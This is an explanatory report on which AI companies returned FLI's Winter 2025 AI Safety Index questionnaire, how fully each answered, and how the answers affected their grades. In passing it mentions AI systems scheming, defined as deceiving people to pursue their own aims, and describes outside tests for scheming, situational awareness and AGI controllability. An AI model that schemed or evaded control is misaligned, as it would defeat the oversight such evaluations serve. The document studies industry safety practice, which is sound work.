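# Which AI companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index

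## How the index and its questionnaire worked

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent a questionnaire to the eight AI companies in its Winter 2025 AI Safety Index. Five answered it (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai), while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

The index is a recurring report card in which outside experts grade leading AI companies on safety. FLI published this edition, the third, in December 2025. The fourth, published in July 2026, is the subject of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The experts work mostly from public material, such as model documentation, research papers, company policies and press reports. Each company could add to this material by answering the questionnaire before the grading began.

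### Who runs the index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it runs on a 2021 endowment from the programmer Vitalik Buterin and accepts no donations from AI companies, including those it grades in the index.

FLI also campaigns for the regulation of AI, so it is not a neutral ratings agency. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October 2025 FLI organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports developing it.

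That date was exactly halfway between the day FLI emailed the questionnaire and the deadline for answers. The companies therefore already had the questions when FLI called for a ban on something that many leading AI developers say they intend to build. A company could have taken that as a reason not to answer, but five answered.

*Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced a further FLI campaign, which would spend up to $8 million to rally Americans behind AI regulation, beginning in five states. *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (Dawn, 2026) describes fierce criticism of FLI from major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House, who regard its work as doomerism that will slow innovation and help China.

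FLI's staff choose the indicators (the individual items of evidence that the experts look at), write the questions, collect the material and pick the experts, but they do not award the grades. The campaign is most visible in one indicator, new in this edition, which records whether anyone at a company has endorsed the superintelligence statement. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the eight experts who graded the companies, is also among the signatories named in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

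### What the index grades

FLI selected the developers of the ten highest-ranked language models on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes, as of 8 October 2025. This gave seven companies. FLI also kept Meta for one more edition, although it no longer had a frontier model, because it was still investing heavily in research towards superintelligence.

The experts grade each company in six domains. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company ran on its current flagship model. Current Harms covers how models perform on safety benchmarks, along with privacy and the marking of AI-generated content. Safety Frameworks covers the document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential Safety covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance & Accountability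 includes legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. Information Sharing includes openness about products and risks, as well as a company's stance on AI legislation. FLI divided 35 indicators among these domains, from four in some to ten in Information Sharing.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a two-page summary of the results, says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" because commercial competition rewards profit over safety.

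### The questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) aimed its questionnaire, which it calls the "company survey", at gaps in public documents. *AI Safety Index* (2025), the full report on the edition, lists whistleblowing policies, outside evaluations of models and companies' internal use of new models as areas where the industry discloses little. The survey has 34 questions, most of them multiple choice, in four parts. The table gives a shortened version of one question from each part.

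| Part | Questions | A sample question | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policies | 16 | Could clauses in staff agreements deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns? | No such clauses; clauses that limit public disclosure only; clauses that the company has promised in writing never to enforce on safety matters; clauses that it does enforce |
| External pre-deployment testing | 6 | What was the deepest access that any outside tester had to the model? | The ordinary service with its filters on; the service with filters off; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; a tool for retraining the model without safety checks; direct access to its internal workings |
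| Internal deployment | 3 | Did outside testing come before or after wide use of the model inside the company? | Before; partly before (all tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence); after; other |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 9 | Is there a plan for keeping the company's future artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial? | No; no, but in preparation; yes, internally (with a reason for not publishing it); yes, publicly (with a link) |

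External pre-deployment testing means that outside organisations test a model's safety before its public release. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. FLI worded that last question on the assumption that every company is trying to build AGI.

Many of the questions have answers that FLI ordered from the weakest practice to the strongest, so a company that picks one rates itself on FLI's scale. For example, on the handling of whistleblowers' reports, the weakest answer is a policy with no deadlines. A stronger answer is that the company acknowledges a report within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. The strongest also lets the whistleblower go to a regulator if the company misses those deadlines.

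The final part covers the most varied topics. FLI asked whether the released model was the same version that went through the last safety tests, roughly how many technical staff work mainly on safety research, and whether the company can withdraw a faulty model worldwide within 12 hours. In one question about opinions rather than practices, companies could tick the principles they support for keeping an AI model's reasoning legible to humans.

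Almost half of the 34 questions in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), in the copy Anthropic returned, are about whistleblowing. The form opens with a question about whether the company has a whistleblowing policy and whether the public can read it. A company that chooses "Prefer not to answer" or says it has no policy skips the other 15 questions on the subject. The testing part has a similar exit for companies that commissioned no outside tests. A company could therefore answer every question it was shown and still return far fewer than 34 answers.

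FLI also told companies that they could skip any question they found difficult or inconvenient. They could share a personal link among colleagues, fill in the form over several sittings, add explanations in text boxes and point to public documents. FLI asked them to leave out confidential information because it planned to publish every response in full after grading. It published the five companies' full answers side by side in an appendix to the report.

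FLI asked about matters that companies tend not to publish, but promised to make every answer public. A company with an embarrassing practice or a legitimate secret therefore had good reason to leave a question blank. Readers cannot tell from a blank answer whether the cause was embarrassment, secrecy or a lack of time.

The six questions on outside testing concern each company's most capable public model. FLI listed those models on the form, but the list differs between two versions. Anthropic's copy lists Claude 4 Opus, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, with no entry for Alibaba Cloud. The version in FLI's report lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the flagship models that the index evaluates. The older names were probably left over from the summer edition, whose questions FLI reused so that it could compare answers over time. A respondent that followed the older list would have described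 the testing of a different model from the one under review.

The process took about seven weeks. FLI emailed the questionnaire on 13 October 2025 and gave companies 18 days, until 31 October, to answer. It stopped collecting evidence of any kind on 8 November. The experts received the material on 10 November and had until 20 November to grade it. Cumming (2025) announced the results for FLI on 2 December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, while Reuters' *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) gives the release date as 3 December. Cumming's announcement calls all eight graded companies "participating", including the three that did not answer the questionnaire.

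### From evidence to grade

FLI's staff sorted the evidence for each domain into a set of grading sheets. For every indicator, the sheets describe what is being assessed and usually why it matters, then list what FLI found about each company. Questionnaire answers are labeled and appear beside the public evidence under the relevant indicator. For example, FLI used answers about emergency response for the Information Sharing indicator on reporting serious incidents, and answers about the state of a company's safety framework for the one on commitments that developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Besides the grading sheets, the experts received the questionnaire results.

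The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. This applies to public documents as well as questionnaire answers, but answers about unpublished policies are harder for others to check because there is no public text to compare them with.

In the sheets, FLI also noted the relevant parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI for each domain and described the Chinese rules that apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It added the Chinese material in this edition because companies in China face more binding regulation and are less accustomed to publishing voluntary safety policies, so a comparison by American or British standards could be misleading.

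Eight volunteers graded the companies: six professors, a specialist in AI governance at Berkeley, and the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a letter from A+ to F. The grading sheets define each letter in absolute terms, so the experts did not rank the companies against one another. In the Information Sharing domain, an A requires detailed and verifiable disclosure and full cooperation with external evaluations, while a C fits a company that offers "limited or curated" information and takes part in outside efforts selectively.

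The experts could weigh the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. For Governance & Accountability, one expert might treat a missing whistleblowing policy as decisive, while another might give more weight to the company's legal structure. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much each indicator counted.

The arithmetic after that is simple. FLI converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. The domain score is the average of the experts' grades, provided that at least three of them graded the domain, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores:

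domain score = sum of the experts' grades ÷ number of experts who graded the domain

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

Suppose four experts give a company a B, a B-, a C+ and a C in one domain. These grades are worth 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 2.0, so the domain score is 2.5. If the last expert had given a B instead of a C because of a questionnaire answer, the domain score would rise to 2.75, but the overall score would rise by only about 0.04. FLI rounds down when it converts scores back to letters, so Anthropic's overall 2.67 is a C+, because a B- starts at 2.7.

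Every domain carries the same weight in the overall score, however many indicators it contains, so the ten in Information Sharing together count as much as the four in Existential Safety. One of the Information Sharing indicators, "FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement", covers whether a company returned the questionnaire. A company that replied could therefore raise its score both through its answers and by replying at all. The grading sheet has only two entries for this indicator, "Survey Response Submitted" and "None Received", so a company that skipped half the questions gets the same entry as one that answered them all.

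## Which companies answered, how fully, and which did not

Of the five respondents, OpenAI wrote long answers to all four parts of the questionnaire, Google DeepMind left two parts blank, and Z.ai skipped one. The table is based on the answers in the appendix to the Future of Life Institute's report.

| Company | Returned? | Parts left blank | Most informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | None | Outside safety tests finished after many teams in the company were already using the model |
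| Anthropic | Yes | None, but some single questions | Staff agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Internal deployment; safety practices, frameworks and teams | Whistleblowers may go to a regulator if the company misses its deadlines |
| xAI | Yes | None, but some single questions | The company has no plan for keeping AGI controllable |
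| Z.ai | Yes | Whistleblowing policies | Outside testers may publish their findings without the company's approval |
| Meta | No | All | None |
| DeepSeek | No | All | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | All | None |

FLI's press release is unreliable on who answered. In it, Cumming calls all eight companies "participating" and writes that five took part in the survey "for the first time". The second claim is wrong if it means that each of the five was new to the survey, because the Future of Life Institute (2025) had already published responses from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in July 2025. Of the five respondents, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not answered in the summer.

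### OpenAI

OpenAI named the organisations that tested GPT-5 before release and explained what each did. METR measured how well the model could work on its own. Apollo Research tested it for scheming, which means deceiving people to pursue its own aims. SecureBio tested its biological capabilities and Pattern Labs its hacking skills. The American and British governments' AI testing institutes also had early access. OpenAI showed the British institute unpublished details of its safeguards so that it could look for weaknesses more easily. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted in its sheet on external testing that testers received early versions of the model as well as the final release candidates.

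OpenAI also disclosed the limits it places on outside testers. They may publish freely about a released model if they test it separately, but results from before the release fall under a non-disclosure agreement and need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI makes the final decision on what appears in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. It noted that METR had published a report after such a review and had said the review did not change METR's conclusions.

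The answer that reflects worst on OpenAI is that outside tests of GPT-5 came after "broad internal deployment" (Future of Life Institute, 2025), meaning that many teams already had access to the model for normal work. The completed tests could inform the decision to release GPT-5 to the public, but they came too late to inform the decision to let staff use it widely.

OpenAI chose none of the listed answers when FLI asked what safety testing it requires before such internal use. It wrote that models at the "Critical" level of its safety framework, or on course to reach it, will need extra safeguards during development, and that it has no such models. The answer does not specify what testing, if any, OpenAI requires for models below that level. OpenAI had given the same answer, word for word, in the summer responses that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published.

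OpenAI again avoided the listed answers when FLI asked whether the company has a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial. It cited its mission and its foundation's $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", and linked to a post about its approach to safety. Only the linked post is relevant to the question, because a funding commitment is not a plan for controlling AGI.

On other points, OpenAI plainly disclosed gaps in its policies. It has no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body when a model exceeds the level of risk it considers unacceptable. In its whistleblowing answers, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published as a separate sheet, OpenAI said its policy sets no deadlines for handling reports, and it did not list former employees among the people protected from retaliation.

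OpenAI chose "Full" protection for staff who take concerns outside the company, in answer to a whistleblowing question that mentions regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. A reader who saw only the chosen option would think that OpenAI's policy also protects staff who go to the press.

### Anthropic

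Anthropic often referred readers to its other publications. In the copy of its form that the Future of Life Institute published, the answer on outside testing consists of links to its system cards and its transparency hub, a website about its safety practices. Its answer on emergency response refers to the same hub and to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic ticked none of the five emergency measures listed, such as having run a live drill in the past year.

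FLI had invited companies to answer with links, which is reasonable if the documents contain the information, but readers still have to work out which passage answers which question. Anthropic linked to the system card for Claude Opus 4 instead of the one for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because the model list on its form was outdated, though it also linked to its whole library of system cards.

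Anthropic said least about its internal use of models. It appears to have left blank the questions on when outside tests took place and what testing it requires before wide internal use. On safeguards, it wrote only that it has a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use, without saying whether it has any of the safeguards FLI listed, such as keeping records of everything staff ask a model to do.

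Anthropic disclosed more about whistleblowing. It said that it had a policy but had not published it, and expected to share more "in the near future". It said the policy covers all five kinds of concern that FLI listed, including misleading statements to regulators or the public about what a model can do. Anthropic was also the only respondent to say that its staff agreements contain no clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that their agreements limit public disclosure. Anthropic did not answer the question about deadlines for investigations.

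Anthropic and xAI each said they had put most of their safety framework into practice. The Future of Life Institute asked companies that chose this answer to say what was still missing and when they expected to finish, but both left that box empty.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind answered the first half of the form in detail and then stopped. It gave some of the strongest answers on whistleblowing. It was the only respondent to say it had deadlines for handling whistleblowers' reports, and it chose the most demanding option, which lets whistleblowers go to a regulator if the company misses a deadline. It also said that its whistleblowing team includes AI experts and can hire outside ones without management's approval. It linked to Google's general code of conduct as its public policy and mentioned "several internal policies" that outsiders cannot read.

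The company also gave useful detail on outside testing. It said Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among the organisations that tested Gemini 2.5, in areas such as cyberattacks, autonomy and extremism. Testers delivered interim findings before the launch and continued their work afterwards. Google DeepMind publishes only its own summaries of their findings and decides what goes into them. The source it linked to was a *Time* article about 60 British lawmakers who accused Google of breaking a safety pledge.

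Google DeepMind left two parts of the questionnaire blank, which together contain 12 of the 34 questions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) therefore has no answer from the company on whether outside tests came before wide internal use, how many people work on safety, whether it has a plan for controlling AGI, or how quickly it could withdraw a faulty model. FLI nevertheless praises the company for "completing" the survey, which overstates how much it answered.

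### xAI

xAI mostly ticked boxes and left the spaces for explanations empty. It said that outside organisations had tested its model before release but did not name any. It said that it had a whistleblowing policy but did not explain why the policy was private. Neither answer gives an outsider much to check.

Several of xAI's answers were the weakest options on the form. Its whistleblowing policy covers only violations of law, sets no deadlines and doesn't specify which forms of retaliation it forbids. The company has no written policy on notifying outside authorities about a model with unacceptable risks. Asked about a plan for keeping AGI controllable, safe and beneficial, it answered "No", although it could have chosen "No, but we're working on it". These answers are easier to believe than flattering ones because a company has little reason to invent them.

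xAI also reported no formal risk management requirements for using new models internally. In the same part of the form, it said that outside tests had finished before wide internal use began, and that it restricts staff access to versions of its models without safety training. These answers are compatible if xAI takes such precautions without a formal rule. In that case, however, nothing in its stated requirements would oblige it to take them with the next model.

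It skipped the questions about its safety research teams and its preparations for an emergency.

### Z.ai

Z.ai chose "Prefer not to answer" at the start of the whistleblowing section and so skipped all of it. FLI could not tell from this whether the company has a whistleblowing policy.

Z.ai answered much more of the rest. It named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, as its outside tester, and described the subject of the tests as "General Safety Issues". FLI had asked about tests for specific dangerous capabilities, so the answer does not show that CAICT ran any. Z.ai also said that outside testers may publish their findings after release without its approval, and it attached no conditions. OpenAI gave that permission only for separate tests of the released model.

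Z.ai was also the only company to say how many of its technical staff work mainly on safety. It gave a figure of 20 to 30 but preferred not to describe what they do. One of the three teams it listed handles post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Much of that work usually has little to do with safety, so the figure may be too high.

The company ticked all five emergency measures, including a successful test of withdrawing a model worldwide and a 24-hour duty roster. It said its rules for internal use are as strict as those for public release, and that it was preparing a plan for controlling AGI.

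Another answer, which appears from its place in the appendix to be Z.ai's, conflicts with the one after it. FLI asked whether companies had trained their model to excel at dangerous tasks to find out how much harm it could do in the wrong hands. The company chose "Comprehensive", which means tests in at least three high-risk areas, but then ticked only one area. The respondent may have misread the question or left the list unfinished. Such inconsistencies are a reason to be cautious about the ticked boxes elsewhere on the form.

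### Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud

FLI lists "None Received" for these three companies. That does not show whether any of them refused, missed the deadline or overlooked the email, so "did not answer" is more accurate than "declined". In its recommendations, FLI urges all three to complete the survey next time.

Answers from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek could have filled gaps in the public record. Meta's code of conduct refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy", but FLI could not find a public copy. Alibaba's code of ethics mentions whistleblower rules without setting them out in full, and FLI found no public whistleblower policy for DeepSeek. Each company could have described its rules in the questionnaire without publishing the underlying document, as Anthropic and xAI did. Meta could also have said how much of its published safety framework it had put into practice, which FLI lists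 as unclear.

### Possible reasons for not answering

A company may not want to help an organisation that campaigns against its plans. This explanation fits Meta best, since FLI's grading sheets quote Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissing the idea that AI threatens human existence as "complete B.S." But the October call to ban superintelligence cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta and DeepSeek had not answered in the summer either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered, although FLI criticises both for lobbying against state AI laws and nobody in their leadership signed the call. Among the eight companies, only Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed it.

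The 18-day deadline may also have mattered, since a lawyer probably has to approve answers about staff contracts and whistleblowers. It is a weaker explanation for Meta and DeepSeek, which FLI had also graded in the summer using the same questions. Alibaba Cloud was new to the index and had no earlier answers to reuse. Lack of time could also explain why Google DeepMind stopped halfway through the form, though it may have preferred not to discuss the later topics.

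Disclosure habits are another possible explanation for the Chinese companies, though not for Meta. FLI's grading sheets cite a Reuters report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. A company under such an instruction might be similarly cautious about a foreign campaign group's public survey, even though it is not a media interview. Z.ai's response shows that a Chinese developer can answer, and in more detail than some American ones. Local norms may still have influenced its decision to skip the part on whistleblowing, because FLI notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety.

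The non-respondents may also be companies that rarely take part in voluntary schemes. FLI recorded each company's position on three voluntary schemes besides its own questionnaire. The G7's Hiroshima process is the most similar, because companies fill in a long questionnaire on safety and governance, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes their answers.

| Company | FLI questionnaire | G7 Hiroshima report | EU code of practice | 2024 Seoul commitments |
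|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Returned | Submitted | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Returned | Submitted | Signed | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Returned | Submitted | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Returned | None | Signed the safety and security chapter | Signed |
| Z.ai | Returned | None | No public position | Signed |
| Meta | Not received | None | Declined | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Not received | None | No public position | Not signed |
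| Alibaba Cloud | Not received | None | No public position | Not signed |

The pattern gives this explanation some support. None of the companies that ignored FLI's questionnaire submitted a Hiroshima report, while three of those that answered did. The evidence is strongest for Meta, which is based in a G7 country and openly declined to sign the EU code. It is weaker for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which, as FLI points out, are based outside the G7. xAI and Z.ai also do not fit the pattern, since they answered FLI without submitting a Hiroshima report.

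Another possible test is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual rating of how open AI developers are about their models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were first included in 2025, so the two earlier editions have no record of their behaviour. Their inclusion in 2025 does not show that they cooperated, because a rating organisation can score a company without its help, as FLI did with all three non-respondents.

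## What answering did to the grades

All five respondents scored higher than all three non-respondents in the Winter 2025 index, but the lowest-scoring respondent, Z.ai (1.12), beat the highest-scoring non-respondent, Meta (1.10), by only 0.02. The table shows the scores the Future of Life Institute published.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
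|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 3.18 | 2.43 | 2.65 | 1.22 | 2.82 | 3.74 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 3.00 | 1.77 | 2.55 | 1.00 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.68 | 2.10 | 2.45 | 1.15 | 1.80 | 2.28 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 1.18 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| Meta (no answer) | 1.10 (D) | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.62 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
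| DeepSeek (no answer) | 1.02 (D) | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 1.74 |
| Alibaba Cloud (no answer) | 0.98 (D-) | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 1.34 | 1.54 |

### Credit for returning the form

Information Sharing is the only domain in which every respondent outscored every non-respondent, and returning the questionnaire is one of that domain's indicators. Respondents scored from 1.92 to 3.74, and non-respondents from 0.85 to 1.74.

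The experts' real weights are unknown, but a hypothetical case gives a rough idea of how much a returned form could be worth. Suppose that the experts gave all ten indicators in the domain equal weight, and that Meta's mark for this one rose from an F (0) to an A (4.0):

change in domain score = 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.4

change in overall score = 0.4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.07

Calculated from the domain scores, Meta's overall score would then rise from 1.098 to 1.165, moving it past Z.ai (1.118) but leaving it just below xAI (1.175). The same credit would raise Alibaba Cloud's score from 0.98 to 1.04, and its grade from a D- to a D.

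The real effect could be larger or smaller. Each expert gives one letter grade for the whole domain, so returning the questionnaire might leave that grade unchanged or move it to the next letter.

Under the same assumption, subtracting the 0.4 from Z.ai's Information Sharing score would leave it at 1.52, below both DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The indicator itself could therefore be why every respondent outscored every non-respondent in this domain.

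In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the experts gave OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI some credit for submitting responses. In the winter report, however, the institute gives other reasons for the low Information Sharing scores. It attributes Meta's low score to leaders who dismiss existential risk and to lobbying against AI laws, and the Chinese companies' scores mostly to how little they communicate in public.

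### The whistleblowing answers

The content of the answers most clearly affected one indicator in Governance & Accountability, the quality of whistleblowing policies. FLI's staff scored each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy protects former employees. They used public documents and questionnaire answers, and gave 0 wherever they had no information. A company that neither published its policy nor described it in the questionnaire would therefore score the same as a company with no policy.

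The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports averages of 4.9 for Google DeepMind, 4.8 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Anthropic, 2.2 for Meta, 1.0 for xAI, 0.5 for Alibaba Cloud, and 0 for DeepSeek and Z.ai. FLI attributes Google DeepMind's top score to its detailed disclosures in the questionnaire.

A company's answer to a question often matches its score on the related item. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked all six groups that a policy might protect from retaliation, and FLI gave both of them 10 for coverage. OpenAI ticked two groups and got 3. OpenAI also did not tick the box for concerns about misleading statements on what AI can do, and it got 0 on the matching item, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind got 8.

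Returning the form did not guarantee a good score. Meta did not answer but scored higher than xAI, because its public code of conduct describes several ways to report a concern, including a line run by an outside company. xAI answered, but described a narrow policy with few protections. Z.ai skipped this part of the form and got a 0, as did DeepSeek, which returned nothing.

Some scores don't seem to match the answers. Google DeepMind claimed the strictest deadlines on the form, but FLI gave it 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months. Full marks on both items would have raised its average from 4.9 to about 5.6.

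OpenAI, by contrast, seems to have benefited from a mismatch between the option it chose and its explanatory note. It got 10 for protecting staff who go to the media, although the note mentions only government agencies. FLI probably scored the option and overlooked the note.

A high whistleblowing average did not guarantee a high Governance grade. Google DeepMind had the best average but scored only 1.80 in Governance, well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba Cloud averaged 0.5 on whistleblowing but still had the best Governance score of the five lowest-ranked companies. The domain has three other indicators, including legal structure and companies' past treatment of whistleblowers, and the experts could give those more weight.

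### Answers about testing and safety frameworks

Z.ai probably gained the most from the rest of the form. It scored 1.50 in Risk Assessment, against 1.00 for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The Future of Life Institute writes that Z.ai stood out for letting outside testers publish their results uncensored, and for having outside tests done before wide internal use. Both points come from Z.ai's answers to the questionnaire.

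xAI gave an even stronger answer than Z.ai about the timing of outside tests, but it did not name any testers. Its Risk Assessment score was 1.18, exactly the same as Meta's.

In Safety Frameworks, Z.ai scored 0.88, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.55. None of the three has a public framework. The experts gave Z.ai some recognition for investing in a safety team and for a promise to regulators, both of which it had described in the questionnaire.

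FLI appears to have misread that promise. Z.ai chose an answer saying that its policy requires "prompt disclosure" to a regulator when a model exceeds the level of risk the company considers unacceptable. FLI describes this as a commitment to disclose "system prompts", the standing instructions that steer a chatbot, but Z.ai promised only to notify regulators quickly.

In Existential Safety, the experts welcomed Z.ai's statement that it was preparing a plan for controlling AGI, as well as the emergency measures it had ticked on the questionnaire. Z.ai still got an F, but it scored 0.33, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.00.

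If the answers account for all of Z.ai's lead over those two companies in these three domains, they added about 0.19 to its overall score, almost three times the hypothetical credit for returning the form. They probably added less, because Z.ai's leaders had also spoken publicly about existential risk.

Frank answers could also give the experts something to criticise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all acknowledged limits on what outside testers may publish. The Future of Life Institute cites these limits as evidence that the industry falls short of independent oversight. Meta disclosed nothing in the questionnaire, so it could not draw this criticism there.

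### Answers that FLI contradicted

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) compared some answers with the public record. Google DeepMind presented Google's code of conduct as its public whistleblowing policy, but FLI recorded in the grading sheet that the company has no public-facing policy. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the code tells staff how to raise concerns but is not the company's only policy on the subject.

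The entry also wrongly cites the questionnaire as FLI's source for saying that there is no public policy, when Google DeepMind had answered the opposite. The same wording appears in xAI's entry, where it is correct, so FLI may have copied it from there. It is therefore unclear whether FLI's staff rejected Google DeepMind's answer or overlooked it.

Z.ai said it had published its safety framework and was putting it into practice. FLI repeated this answer in the grading sheet but added that it had found no public framework online. The experts could see both statements, and Z.ai's low score in Safety Frameworks suggests that most of them did not take its answer at face value.

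These checks were possible because both claims were about public documents. FLI had to take on trust that Z.ai had rehearsed an emergency and that Google DeepMind keeps to its deadlines.

Using companies' own answers can favour a company that rates itself generously. Anthropic and xAI answered that their safety frameworks were substantially implemented, and the Future of Life Institute copied those answers into the grading sheet, naming the questionnaire as the source. OpenAI chose the more modest answer that the work was in progress. Google DeepMind and Meta gave no answer, so their entries list the extent of implementation as unclear. An expert who relied on these entries alone would have ranked xAI above OpenAI.

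### xAI and Z.ai against the non-respondents

The three highest-ranked companies all answered, but they also publish far more about safety than the others, so comparing them with the companies that didn't answer would show little about how answering affected the grades. xAI and Z.ai, which also answered, are a fairer comparison because their overall scores are close to those of Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not. The table gives each group's average, calculated from the published scores.

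| Domain | xAI and Z.ai | Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.34 | 1.06 | +0.28 |
| Current Harms | 0.79 | 1.48 | -0.69 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.19 | 0.91 | +0.28 |
| Existential Safety | 0.37 | 0.11 | +0.26 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.14 | 1.25 | -0.11 |
| Information Sharing | 2.06 | 1.38 | +0.68 |
| Overall | 1.15 | 1.03 | +0.12 |

The two respondents did much worse in Current Harms. Four of the seven indicators in that domain are safety benchmarks, which anyone with access to a model can run. The questionnaire covered none of the seven, so a company could not raise its score there by answering. xAI scored particularly low because its model did exceptionally badly on one of the benchmarks.

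The small deficit in Governance & Accountability is more surprising, since so much of the questionnaire was about whistleblowing. However, neither company scored well on that subject.

Almost all of the overall difference between the two groups comes from Information Sharing. Both groups average 0.96 across the other five domains. Even in Information Sharing, the questionnaire is only one possible cause of the difference. For example, xAI publishes the system prompts for its Grok chatbot, and none of the three non-respondents does the same. With only five companies, a single unusual score can also change the result. Meta's 0.85 considerably lowers the non-respondents' average.

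### Changes from summer to winter

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer in the summer. Both answered in the winter, so if answering had a large effect on grades, they should have improved more than the companies that answered both times or neither time. The table leaves out Alibaba Cloud, which has no summer scores.

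| Company | Questionnaire | Overall | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Whistleblowing quality (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Winter only | 2.64 → 2.67 | 3.70 → 2.82 | 3.70 → 3.74 | 2.4 → 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Winter only | 1.76 → 2.08 | 1.00 → 1.80 | 3.00 → 2.28 | 1.5 → 4.9 |
| OpenAI | Both | 2.10 → 2.31 | 1.70 → 2.54 | 3.00 → 3.00 | 3.6 → 4.8 |
| xAI | Both | 1.23 → 1.17 | 1.85 → 1.20 | 2.30 → 2.20 | 2.3 → 1.0 |
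| Z.ai | Both | 0.62 → 1.12 | 1.35 → 1.08 | 1.00 → 1.92 | 0 → 0 |
| Meta | Neither | 1.06 → 1.10 | 0.85 → 1.28 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 2.4 → 2.2 |
| DeepSeek | Neither | 0.37 → 1.02 | 1.35 → 1.14 | 0.00 → 1.74 | 0 → 0 |

The overall scores do not fit that prediction. DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire, yet its score rose by 0.65, more than any other company's. Z.ai rose by 0.50, Google DeepMind by 0.32 and Anthropic by only 0.03. Google DeepMind's score for Information Sharing fell by 0.72, even though its newly returned questionnaire counted in that domain.

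Whistleblowing quality is the exception. Google DeepMind's average rose by 3.4 points and Anthropic's by 2.3, the two largest increases. Some of this may be due to changes in FLI's scoring, because OpenAI's average rose by 1.2 even though it had answered both times and its public policy hadn't changed since October 2024. Meta's results also suggest that the scoring was inconsistent. On acknowledging reports within seven days, FLI gave Meta 10 in the summer and 0 in the winter, citing the same code of conduct both times.

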